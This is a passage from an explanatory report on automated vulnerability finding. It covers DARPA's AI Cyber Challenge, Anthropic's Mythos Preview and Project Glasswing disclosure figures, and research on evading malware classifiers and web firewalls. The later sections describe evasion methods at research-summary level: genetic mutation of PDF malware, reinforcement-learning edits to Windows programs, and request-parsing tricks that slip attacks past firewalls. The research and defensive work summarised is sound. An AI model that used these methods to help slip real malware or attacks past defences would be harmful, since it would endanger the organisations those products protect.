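A verifier reruns each candidate proof in a copy of the organisers' environment and checks for a sanitizer error, a hang or exhausted memory. In a delta scan, it also confirms that the input does not crash the old version. It then discards repeats by comparing stack traces, the lists of functions active when the program failed. According to the surviving logs, ATLANTIS generated 1,003 proofs, and 118 passed the organisers' automatic check. Multilang, which uses language models more heavily than the C subsystem, supplied 84 of the 118. But it also runs fuzzers, so this count doesn't show how much the models contributed.

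ATLANTIS sends each new flaw to a group of patching agents, eight in all, and stops when one of them produces a valid patch. The patched program must compile and pass the project's tests, and the proof must no longer trigger the flaw. Before submitting the patch, ATLANTIS also tests it against its other proofs. It could have submitted patches for flaws it had not proved, but Team Atlanta decided against this after long debate, because it relied on the proof to check whether a patch worked.

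### Results and costs

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports large gains over the semifinal of August 2024:

| | Semifinal | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA's corrected count of planted flaws in the final is 63, which matches the count by Zhang and colleagues. Some accounts give 70. The programme's manager, Andrew Carney, showed that number at the award ceremony, with correspondingly lower percentages, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The teams patched 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found. DARPA's article still wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified.

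The table combines the results of seven systems. ATLANTIS, the winner, found 43 flaws by its makers' count, so someone running only that system should expect to find at most 68% of such flaws.

Carney defines the cost per task, about $152, as the cost of one success of any kind, whether a proof, patch, verdict or bundle. With total spending of $359,000, that implies about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, right and wrong, after removing duplicates. The $152 figure probably includes duplicates, since one team, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Dividing the same spending by the 99 correct patches in the study's figures gives about $3,600 per patch, including the cost of finding the flaws but not the two years of engineering. That may still be cheap, since DARPA notes that rewards for reporting a single bug range from hundreds of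 dollars to hundreds of thousands.

### What the systems missed

Zhang and colleagues knew where the flaws were, so they could test how many ordinary fuzzing would find. They ran it on each vulnerable harness for up to six hours on 16 processor cores, and repeated this three times. It found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs must satisfy more complicated rules and many flaws cause hangs instead of crashes.

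The contest systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzing had missed. Fifteen of them were in delta scans, where a model could read a limited code change and work out what input would break the code. Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of the improvement. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the models from any system.

All seven systems missed nine planted flaws. Some of the hardest required an input to pass through several cryptographic steps, and the models' errors accumulated along the way. One PDF harness contained six flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory. One hang was so easy to trigger that the fuzzer kept hitting it and could not reach two deeper flaws.

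Individual systems also missed flaws they could have found, because of mistakes in their own checks. In one project, a single function had five separate memory errors, and several systems treated them as one. Another flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that ran each proof once discarded valid proofs. The organisers ran each proof 100 times by default.

### Comparing the designs

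The finalists divided the work between fuzzers and language models very differently. The figures below come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Team | Approach | Points | Spending | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | many independent fuzzers and model agents | 392.8 | $103,300 | 31 of 37 |
| Trail of Bits | fixed workflow, with cheaper models where ordinary tools fall short | 219.4 | $39,600 | 19 of 24 |
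| Theori | model agents that pursue suspected flaws | 210.7 | $31,800 | 20 of 63 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 23 short scripts, each with its own model strategy | 153.7 | $75,400 | 14 of 60 |
| Shellphish | 53 components covering many techniques | 135.9 | $57,800 | 11 of 11 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | mainly fuzzing, with models writing seeds | 105.0 | $39,800 | 3 of 4 |
| Lacrosse | fuzzing and several models that vote | 9.6 | $7,800 | 1 of 3 |

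The most useful comparison is between Theori and 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied mainly on fuzzing. Theori's leader told reporters that its system would still work without its non-AI parts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Theori earned the most points for proofs in Java, the language in which plain fuzzing did worst, and 42-b3yond-6ug came second to Team Atlanta on proofs in C. Each approach did best where one would expect, which is a good reason to combine them.

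Theori also submitted patches without proofs, and three of them were correct. But most of its patches were wrong, largely because it submitted bursts of bad ones on one or two challenges. The accuracy penalty took 16.3 points off its score, enough to keep it out of second place, which it missed by 8.7 points.

Breakdowns caused most of the gap in points, so the final ranking reflects the merits of these designs less than the totals suggest. Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up about a terabyte of disk space, which probably explains why Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through. Lacrosse's central scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a fault in its submission code. Team Atlanta narrowly avoided a failure too. Hours before the deadline for submitting its system, ATLANTIS, the team noticed that it would not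 patch any file with "fuzz" in its path, and that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names used for testing. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system with only standard techniques could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

### Patches that pass every test

An input that crashes a program shows that the program has a flaw, but a patch that stops the crash may only hide the flaw. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues gave the known crashing inputs to two patching agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and a simple agent from ATLANTIS. Two experts then read every patch that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests. They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches and 26 of the other agent's 57.

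Some of the rejected patches ended an infinite loop after a fixed number of iterations without fixing the cause. Another stopped an image library from crashing but gave the edges of images the wrong colours, an error that no test checked for.

Among the contest systems, Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. The more accurate systems tested each patch against several proofs, fuzzed the patched program for a few minutes, or had a model review the patch. Shellphish's patches were all correct, but it submitted only eleven, so strict filtering may explain much of its accuracy. At these error rates, the patches are useful as drafts, but maintainers still need to read them before accepting them.

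### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws can also help estimate how many natural ones remain. If the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%), and natural flaws are equally easy to find, then the 18 natural flaws they found should be about 86% of a total of 21, leaving about three still to be found.

The estimate is almost certainly far too low, because the natural flaws were harder to find than the planted ones. Many of the projects had already been through continuous fuzzing, so their remaining natural flaws tended to be ones that fuzzers had missed. Ordinary fuzzing found more than half of the planted flaws within hours. The organisers had deliberately made some of the planted flaws easy to find, to test patching. Consistent with this explanation, 12 of the 18 natural flaws were in Java, where fuzzing is weaker, while most of the planted ones were in C.

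Every planted flaw also had to cause a failure that some harness could reach. The 86% therefore does not cover code outside the harnesses, or errors like the bank's negative withdrawal, which cause no crash.

Natural flaws seem to have been harder to patch as well. DARPA counts patches for 11 of the 18 natural flaws (61%), compared with 80% of the planted flaws that the teams found, and Carney's slides list no patches for the six natural flaws in C. Zhang and colleagues count 25 natural flaws, 12 of them patched (48%). The numbers are small, but both patch rates are below the 80% for planted flaws. Planted flaws are a fair way to compare systems that search the same code, but a poor guide to how many flaws those systems would miss in other code.

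### After the contest

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source, but the released code was hard for outsiders to use. ATLANTIS needed a cluster of cloud machines and paid access to several language models. Team Atlanta set out to build a version that runs on a single workstation. It also gave $2 million of its $4 million prize to a Georgia Tech laboratory, partly to keep ATLANTIS searching open-source projects for flaws. The laboratory also develops OSS-CRS, a common platform on which researchers can run and compare parts of such systems.

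DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software and worked with its maintainers. Each team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the end of the programme in March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects. That is more than four times the number of real flaws DARPA counted in the final, but the teams had months instead of six days, and nobody knows how many flaws they missed. By then, language models that work mainly by reading code had also become much better at finding flaws. Zhang and colleagues expect such models to allow simpler systems, but still see a need for fuzzers and other conventional tools to check the models' work.

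## Language models that read code: Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

A fuzzer has no information about what a program is meant to do. A language model can read the code, guess where the programmer went wrong, and run the program only to test the guess.

### From Big Sleep to Mythos Preview

Big Sleep is an agent that two Google teams, Project Zero and DeepMind, built to look for vulnerabilities. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that the agent found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program, in early October 2024, and that SQLite's developers fixed it the same day.

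*From Naptime to Big Sleep* (Willison, 2024) explains that the agent ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and searched for *variants*, new cases of a mistake that somebody has already found and fixed. Attackers kept exploiting such variants, which suggested that fuzzing was missing them. According to Slashdot's *Google's Big Sleep LLM Agent Discovers Exploitable Bug In SQLite*, the agent started from recent changes to SQLite and the programmers' notes on them, and had to look for problems that remained. It found that one function mishandled the value −1, a special marker in a field that normally held no negative numbers.

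The team thought that a fuzzer built for the particular target would probably have been at least as effective as its own method, as quoted by the blogger Hasnain in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that the AI company Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to find security flaws, and Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill at finding them to general progress in coding and reasoning.

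In one test, the researchers ran each model once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 projects that OSS-Fuzz already covers. They graded the worst crash from each run from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, caused about 250 crashes at the two lowest grades and one at grade 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest grades, a handful at grades 3 and 4, and ten at grade 5.

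### How the search works

Compared with the systems in DARPA's contest, the set-up is very simple:

1. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container with no internet connection.
2. The model ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that processes data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5.
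3. A separate agent starts on each file, beginning with the highest ranks. Its instructions are one paragraph that amounts to a request to find a vulnerability.
4. The agent reads the code, forms a hypothesis, and runs the program to test it, adding extra logging or using a debugger if necessary. It repeats this until it either reports that there is no flaw or writes a report with an input that demonstrates one.
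5. Another copy of the model reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and matters. It filters out faults that would affect one user in a million.
6. Professional testers check the most severe findings before anyone tells the maintainers.

In the name-field example, the agent would notice the missing length check, enter a name that is too long, and look for an error from AddressSanitizer. If another part of the program had already shortened the name, no error would appear and the agent would have to revise its guess.

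Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a sanitizer can confirm them reliably. They sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bug reports from Opus 4.6, and all of them described real bugs. Attempting an exploit can also correct a wrong judgement about severity. The model found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that looked unexploitable because a standard defence should have blocked the attack. Only a working exploit showed that the defence did not cover that code.

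Giving each agent its own file reduces how often they find the same flaw. It also leads them to search code that a human expert might skip, assuming someone checked it long ago.

### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security. Its code for sending data over the internet numbers the bytes. In 1998 its developers added a way for the receiver to acknowledge separate ranges of bytes, so the sender only has to resend the missing ones. OpenBSD keeps track of the gaps in a list.

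The code contained two mistakes. First, it checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start. This was normally harmless, because acknowledging bytes that have already arrived changes nothing. Second, it could delete the only gap on the list and then try to attach a new gap to the deleted one, which would crash the machine. This seemed impossible, because the same number would have to come both before the gap and after every byte acknowledged so far.

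These numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock. One way to decide which of two hours is earlier is to go the shorter way round. By that rule, 3 comes before 8 and 8 comes before 1, because each is five hours before the next, yet 1 comes before 3. The rule works for numbers that are close together, as they always are in genuine traffic. Because of the missing check, a number far from the others could get in and meet the seemingly impossible condition.

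Earlier methods could miss this flaw. Neither mistake does damage by itself, so a sanitizer reports nothing until an input triggers both. Few numbers meet the condition, and a fuzzer gets no signal that it is getting closer to one. A person who noticed the second mistake might well have stopped there because the condition seems contradictory. A fuzzer built specifically for this code might still have found the flaw.

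FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed very heavily, provides stronger evidence against fuzzing. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw there in a line that automated tools had run five million times, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). FFmpeg numbers the sections of each picture and uses one large number to mean "no section". The flaw appears when a picture has so many sections that a real one gets that number. Normal videos have only a handful of sections, so running the line millions of times never triggered it. The flaw was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit.

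About 1,000 runs of the search on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. These figures don't include the time people spend checking the results.

### Flaws that cause no crash

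Suppose an online shop lets customers look up invoices by number. It checks that the customer has logged in, but not that the invoice is theirs. A customer who enters a different number can see a stranger's invoice, and the program runs without an error. Recognising the mistake requires knowing that invoices are private. The code may not state that rule, but names, comments and neighbouring functions often suggest it, and a language model can use those clues much as a person would.

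Carlini and colleagues call such mistakes *logic bugs*, gaps between what the code does and what its specification or security rules require. Mythos Preview found ways to log in without a password and ways for strangers to make themselves administrators. Most of these flaws had no patch in April 2026, so Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic's public disclosure dashboard (2026) now lists a complete login bypass in the chat program Rocket.Chat and a way to forge certificates in the encryption library wolfSSL.

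The drawback is that the search no longer has a reliable oracle. Rerunning the attack on the shop proves that a customer can see the invoice, but it doesn't prove that the shop's owners wanted to prevent this, so somebody has to decide what the program was supposed to do.

*The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) describes NOVA, a system that uses several language models to find vulnerabilities in code. NOVA belongs to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The system maps where outside data enters a program, finds potentially dangerous operations, such as opening a file or querying a database, and looks for paths between the two. Other agents then write an attack for each promising path and replay it in a clean copy of the program. In two months, NOVA examined 3,915 open-source projects and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities.

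Only 8% of these were of the kinds that fuzzers handle well, such as memory errors and exhausted resources. Most of the rest were faults in permissions, file paths or the treatment of untrusted text. This is limited evidence about fuzzers, because only 39 of the projects were in C or C++, where memory errors are common, and they supplied 14% of the findings. Most of the others were in languages that manage memory automatically, so Unit 42 could expect a low share of memory errors whatever method it used.

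Different models found surprisingly few of the same flaws. In a comparison on 14 projects, the most productive model found 235 flaws, 185 of which no other model found. Even the least productive model found 93 that all the others missed. Since the other models together missed almost four fifths of the flaws the most productive one found, those projects probably contain many more that none of the models found.

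Outsiders cannot check any of this. Help Net Security pointed out that Unit 42 did not name any affected projects, publish any CVE numbers, or say when it reported the flaws to maintainers. More than half of the findings came from just 82 projects. The replay step makes it likely that most of the attacks work as described, but it does not show that maintainers would consider each one a vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against flaws that have no patch yet, so it benefits from a high count.

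### Found, validated, reported and fixed

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use Mythos Preview before similar models became widely available. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

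Many of the partners searched their own code. In an update in May, Anthropic reported that they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the first month or so. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model. Anthropic itself searched open-source projects, and its public dashboard covers only that part of the work. On 2 November 2026 the dashboard gave these figures, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) helps to interpret:

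| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 | every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any checking |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | findings that an outside security firm has examined |
| Validated | 6,009 | findings the firm confirmed, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix |
| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 sent after review and 3,225 sent directly, without an independent check |
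| Acknowledged | 3,635 | reports that the maintainers have answered |
| Fixed | 629 | flaws for which the maintainers have released a patch |

Quoting only one of these numbers can make the project look like a great success or a failure. The first row counts suspected vulnerabilities. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic prioritizes severe findings, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 they have not reviewed. A row is not always a subset of the one above it, because most of the reports went out without validation.

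The security company VulnCheck has audited the project since its launch. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 37,966 total findings. Of those entries, 217 are marked as fixed, or about 0.6% of all findings.

That percentage is correct but easy to misread, because it includes flaws that maintainers had not been told about. Maintainers had received only 5,087 reports, and by Anthropic's count they had patched 12% of those flaws. That share was up from 6% on 22 May, when the dashboard opened and showed 97 patches for 1,596 reports (Openwall, 2026).

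Publication delays may explain why the ledger shows 217 fixes and the dashboard 629. A ledger entry starts as a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the text of a finding. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Anthropic adds the project's name and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends, which by industry convention is 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch. The delay gives users time to install the patch before attackers learn the details. The public record of a fix can therefore appear weeks after the fix itself, and Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, in batches.

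The figures fit this explanation. Garrity's earlier audit, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), found 421 fixes on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. By November the dashboard had gained 208 and the ledger only 15. Garrity suspected careless record-keeping, which may be part of the reason. For now, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the 412 fixes that are not in the ledger.

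Even the dashboard's count of repaired flaws may be too low, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic then has to find the repair by scanning the code.

VulnCheck also objects that Anthropic has marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419. It takes the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that Anthropic itself had recorded twice. The duplicates show that there are fewer distinct flaws than findings, but not that the findings were false or that somebody else found the flaws first.

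The evidence for that second worry is better. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. VulnCheck also describes an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

### What curl made of its reports

The maintainers of a project are usually the best judges of whether a finding matters. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on about 110 operating systems, is among the most outspoken. In a May 2025 post preserved by Willison (2025), he complained that AI-written reports were overwhelming the project and that it had not received a single valid report made with AI help. The project stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026 (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

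Mythos Preview did better than that, but not as well as its reputation suggested. It reported five vulnerabilities in curl, and the maintainers accepted one, which Stenberg (2026) announced in May in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. According to Garrity's summary, three of the other four were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

In October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends findings to projects that sign up and leaves their maintainers to check them. In November, VulnCheck counted 34 published reports on curl. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

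Six of the 25 assessed is 24%, far below the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. The two percentages cover different reports, and the higher one includes real defects that maintainers may not consider vulnerabilities. For example, if only the user running a program can trigger a crash, an attacker gains nothing from it. The model can detect the defect in the code, but whether it is a vulnerability depends on the project's threat model.

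Estimates of severity have also come down. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, and they extrapolated to thousands of severe flaws among the unchecked findings. By late May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be high or critical. Among the findings in the September ledger that both the model and the software's maintainers had rated, the model put 91.5% in the top two categories and the maintainers only 51.3%. The maintainers' figure covers a limited set of published findings, but they know how people use their software, so their ratings probably deserve more weight than the model's.

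### The shortage of people

Anthropic says flaws are found faster than they are fixed because people have to check them first. One of six outside firms has to reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix, and write a report. The firms had reviewed about 1,750 of the severe findings by late May and 6,376 findings of all kinds by early November, which is roughly 28 a day. At that rate, reviewing the remaining findings would take about three years, even if the models found nothing more.

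Adding reviewers would not be enough, because the maintainers are overloaded too. In the spring, some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches. Severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers, which avoids the queue for review but means the maintainers must also assess the reports. At curl, the maintainers had to assess 25 reports to confirm six minor vulnerabilities, and nine more were still waiting.

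In *The curl summer of Bliss with Daniel and Stefan*, Bressers (2026) interviews two of curl's maintainers and says that finding a flaw now takes far fewer resources, while fixing one takes as many as before. He also reports that curl took no vulnerability reports for a month and that nothing much happened. This is some comfort for tired volunteers, but one uneventful month at a well-maintained project is weak evidence that other projects can safely wait.

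Companies that repair their own code move faster because they do not have to persuade a volunteer or wait for an outside review. In May, Anthropic reported that customers of its commercial scanning tool had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, using a weaker model than Mythos Preview.

A released patch protects only the people who install it. It also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was. According to Zou, organisations take an average of 55 days to install a patch.

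## Evading security products: malware detectors and web firewalls

Until software is patched, many organisations rely on products that try to block attacks as they arrive, such as malware detectors, which examine files, and web application firewalls, which examine requests to a website. Many of these products include learned classifiers, which an attacker can try to fool in much the same way as the cat classifier. Unlike a picture, though, a program may stop working after a slight change to its bytes.

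### Feature space and problem space

A malware classifier usually works on *features*, which are numbers computed from a file, such as its size or the number of pages in a document. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the *feature space*, which contains lists of these numbers, from the *problem space*, which contains the files themselves. An attack in problem space has to produce a working file, not just a list of numbers that the classifier accepts.

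Suppose a detector scores PDF documents by

s = 4.5 − 2 × (number of pages) + (number of fonts)

and flags any document that scores above zero. A malicious document with one page and no fonts scores 2.5. On paper, two more pages would bring it down to −1.5. But if every real page comes with a font of its own, each page lowers the score by only 1. Two pages bring it to 0.5, which is still too high, and the attacker needs a third. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes *side-effect features*.

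With pictures, the gradient tells the attacker which pixels to change. With programs there is usually no formula that leads from the desired features back to a file, and some combinations of features belong to no file at all. The attacker has to change the file, compute its new features and see whether the change helped. Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on this search:

- *Available transformations* are the changes that the attacker can make automatically. Adding code is often easier than removing it.
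- *Preserved semantics* means that the file must still do its work. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the attacker has to rely on tests.
- *Plausibility* means that the file must not look odd to a human analyst.
- *Robustness to preprocessing* means that the change must survive ordinary clean-up. If an attack adds permissions that an Android app never uses, a detector can defeat it by ignoring unused permissions.

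To show that an attack could meet all four, they transplanted working code between Android apps from a collection of 170,000. They evaded a leading classifier and a hardened version of it, in only a few minutes per app on average. Much of the earlier work had tested attacks only in feature space, so some of those attacks may have been impossible to carry out.

### Evolving PDF malware: EvadeML

In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) had already built a search that produced real files. Their system, EvadeML, uses *genetic programming*, which imitates evolution by changing candidates at random and keeping the fittest. It targeted two classifiers of PDF files. PDFrate has 1,000 decision trees that use features such as page counts and object lengths, and its score is the share of trees that vote "malicious". Hidost checks which of 6,087 structural paths occur in the document,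 and its developers designed it to resist evasion.

A PDF file is a tree of objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts. EvadeML starts with a malicious file that the classifier detects and proceeds as follows:

1. It makes a population of 48 variants. Each object has a one-in-ten chance of mutating, which means that EvadeML deletes it, replaces it, or inserts another object after it. New objects come from three harmless documents.
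2. It opens every variant in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual machine with an old version of Adobe's PDF reader, and checks whether the file still tries to contact the same internet addresses as the original.
3. It also submits the variant to the classifier. Against PDFrate, a variant that still works gets a fitness of 0.5 minus its score, so anything above zero has evaded detection. A broken variant gets the lowest possible fitness.
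4. It keeps the fittest variants and replaces the broken ones with the original file or one of the best variants so far. It then mutates them again, for up to 20 generations.

The search therefore needs two oracles, the classifier to measure whether detection is becoming less likely and the sandbox to check that the file is still malicious. Without the sandbox, the search could evade the classifier by deleting the malicious part of the file.

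EvadeML found variants of all 500 malicious files that evaded each of the two classifiers. Against PDFrate, it took about a week on one desktop computer and produced 16,985 evasive variants. It saved time by trying sequences of changes that had worked on earlier files. Inserting a single page was enough for 155 of the 500 files, while the hardest needed hundreds of changes. In one example, adding harmless pages lowered PDFrate's score from 0.998 to 0.43 without affecting the attack. The classifiers had learned features common in the malicious training files, many of them unrelated to the malicious behavior.

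The attacker in this experiment had a private copy of each classifier that returned exact scores and never changed. The experiment used only 500 of the 10,980 malware files, mainly because most showed no network activity in the sandbox. Xu and colleagues argue that a real attacker would not have this problem, since malware authors can build a test for their own program. That seems right, but the experiment does not show how well the search would work against a product that notices repeated probing.

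Hidost did poorly even before the attack. Its developers had reported accuracy above 99.9%, but it detected only 502 of the 1,384 working malicious files from which the researchers chose their final set. The researchers had unpacked and rebuilt those files, which may explain part of the gap.

A defender could try to rely on features that malware needs in order to work. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) explored this approach and tested it mainly with EvadeML.

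### Reinforcement learning with yes-or-no answers

Commercial detectors often return only a verdict. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) assumed an attacker who sees only this verdict. The target was a malware classifier for Windows programs, trained on 100,000 files. A reinforcement learning agent chose from a list of changes meant to preserve a program's behaviour, such as renaming its sections, adding content it never uses, or compressing it. The agent could make up to ten changes to each file, and received a reward of 10 if the classifier then classified the file as harmless and nothing otherwise.

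After 50,000 practice changes for each type of malware, the researchers tested the agent on 200 new files and compared it with changes picked at random:

| Malware | Trained agent | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| General collection | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a virus) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

The training had achieved almost nothing. With at most 200 files per row, a difference of one percentage point is no more than two files. The agent had mostly learned to exploit the same weakness as the random changes, in fewer steps.

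Even these rates may be too high, because no sandbox checked whether the altered programs still worked. When Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the evasive files, only eight worked properly. If that share held generally, the 24% would fall to about 19%.

Retraining the classifier on evasive ransomware cut the agent's success on ransomware from 12% to 8%. However, the editing software left recognisable traces in every file it changed. The classifier may have learned to detect those traces instead of the malware, in which case a criminal using different software would face no extra difficulty.

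The lack of scores does not fully explain why the agent did so much worse than EvadeML. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes an attack that targeted the same two PDF classifiers as EvadeML but, like the agent, received only yes-or-no answers. The attack computed its own score by counting the changes a file needed before the verdict flipped, and it used a sandbox to check that the malware still worked. According to Anderson and colleagues, it evaded the classifiers with every file tested. The agent's limit of ten changes and the differences between PDFs and Windows programs probably also contributed to its worse results.

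Later searches against other detectors have done better than the 2018 agent. *MERLIN* (2022) reports that reinforcement learning got 74% of files past a classifier of Windows programs and 70% past a commercial antivirus product. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) reports a 68% success rate for genetic search on Linux malware.

### Requests that two programs read differently

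Attackers can also exploit the way a detector reads its input. Xu and colleagues point out that some malware authors deliberately create malformed PDFs. The detector's *parser*, which splits the file into its components, then fails or misreads the file, while the victim's PDF reader still opens it.

Web application firewalls can fail in the same way. A firewall splits each request into fields and blocks the request if a field matches a known attack pattern. The application behind the firewall then splits the request again with different code. If a request contains two conflicting indications of where its fields begin, the firewall may follow one while the application follows the other. The firewall may then inspect only harmless text while the application receives the attack.

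In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) looked for such disagreements using a form of differential testing. They tested five popular firewalls with default settings, starting with simple, well-known attacks that all five blocked in their ordinary form. A fuzzer then changed everything in the request except the attack. They sent the altered requests through the firewalls to small test applications built with common web frameworks.

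A request counted as a bypass only if it got past the firewall and the application recovered the attack intact. The second condition serves the same purpose as EvadeML's sandbox. Most firewalls let through requests they cannot parse, but applications frequently reject those requests. Without the second condition, more than half of the altered requests might have counted as bypasses.

The researchers obtained 1,207 bypasses from 373,670 requests, after removing those with unnecessary changes. JSON and XML, two formats for structured data, accounted for 557 and 299 bypasses, and the format for forms with file uploads accounted for 351. These totals count each pairing of firewall and framework separately, so the same trick can appear several times. The researchers also sorted the bypasses into 24 kinds, which is probably a better measure of how much they found. The paper's abstract reports bypasses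 for all five firewalls, but its results show none against Amazon's.

The makers of the other four accepted the findings:

- Google classed the problem as a vulnerability of the "insecure by default" kind and paid a reward.
- Cloudflare confirmed the bypasses and said that it was working on a fix.
- ModSecurity, an open-source firewall, acknowledged all the bypasses reported to it.
- Microsoft acknowledged them in the rules that were its default during the study. It was already replacing these with newer rules that address the problem.

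To see how widely the bypasses might apply, Akhavani and colleagues examined the password-reset pages of about 50 popular websites. More than 90% accepted the same data in either the ordinary form format or the file-upload format, so an attacker could switch to the one with known bypasses. The researchers sent no attacks to these sites, so the result does not show how many an attacker could have harmed. That also depends on whether the application has a flaw the attack can use.

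As a remedy, they built a program that sits in front of the firewall and either rewrites a request in strict standard form or rejects it. In a test on 63 bypasses in the file-upload format, it rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. This is good evidence that stricter parsing works, though only for one format. Vendors may hesitate to adopt it, because strict rules can turn away legitimate customers whose software sends slightly irregular requests.

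WAFFLED is more a new method than a new class of attack, by the measure of novelty used earlier. As early as 2001, researchers had described closely related ways to evade network intrusion detectors, which watch traffic for signs of a break-in.

### Malware that every detector first missed

The experiments so far used attacks that researchers made. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) uses malware that had already got past real products. Its dataset describes 3.2 million files first submitted between September 2023 and December 2024 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. It includes a "challenge set" of 6,315 files that no product flagged at first, but that at least five flagged when VirusTotal rescanned them a month or more later.

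Joyce and colleagues then trained a standard classifier on the first year of data. On ordinary files from the following 12 weeks, it caught 94.5% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files. It did much worse on the challenge set, where the chance that it scored a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one fell from 99.7% to 95.4%. It therefore ranked such pairs wrongly about 15 times as often.

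Another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, fell from 0.997 in the ordinary test to 0.572 in the challenge test. A perfect score is 1, and a classifier scores well by finding malware without raising many false alarms. The measure tends to fall when malware is rarer, and only about 2% of the files in the challenge test were malicious, compared with half in the ordinary test. But rarity cannot explain the whole drop, because the classifier scored 0.899 in another test where less than 1% of the files were malicious. The malware in that test came from 75 families that were absent from the training data, so evasive malware seems to be harder to detect than malware that is merely new.

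The dataset probably understates the problem. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it on the later scan, so malware that every product still missed would count as harmless. The labels also do not record whether the makers of the 6,315 files evaded detection by an automated search, by hand or by luck.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?
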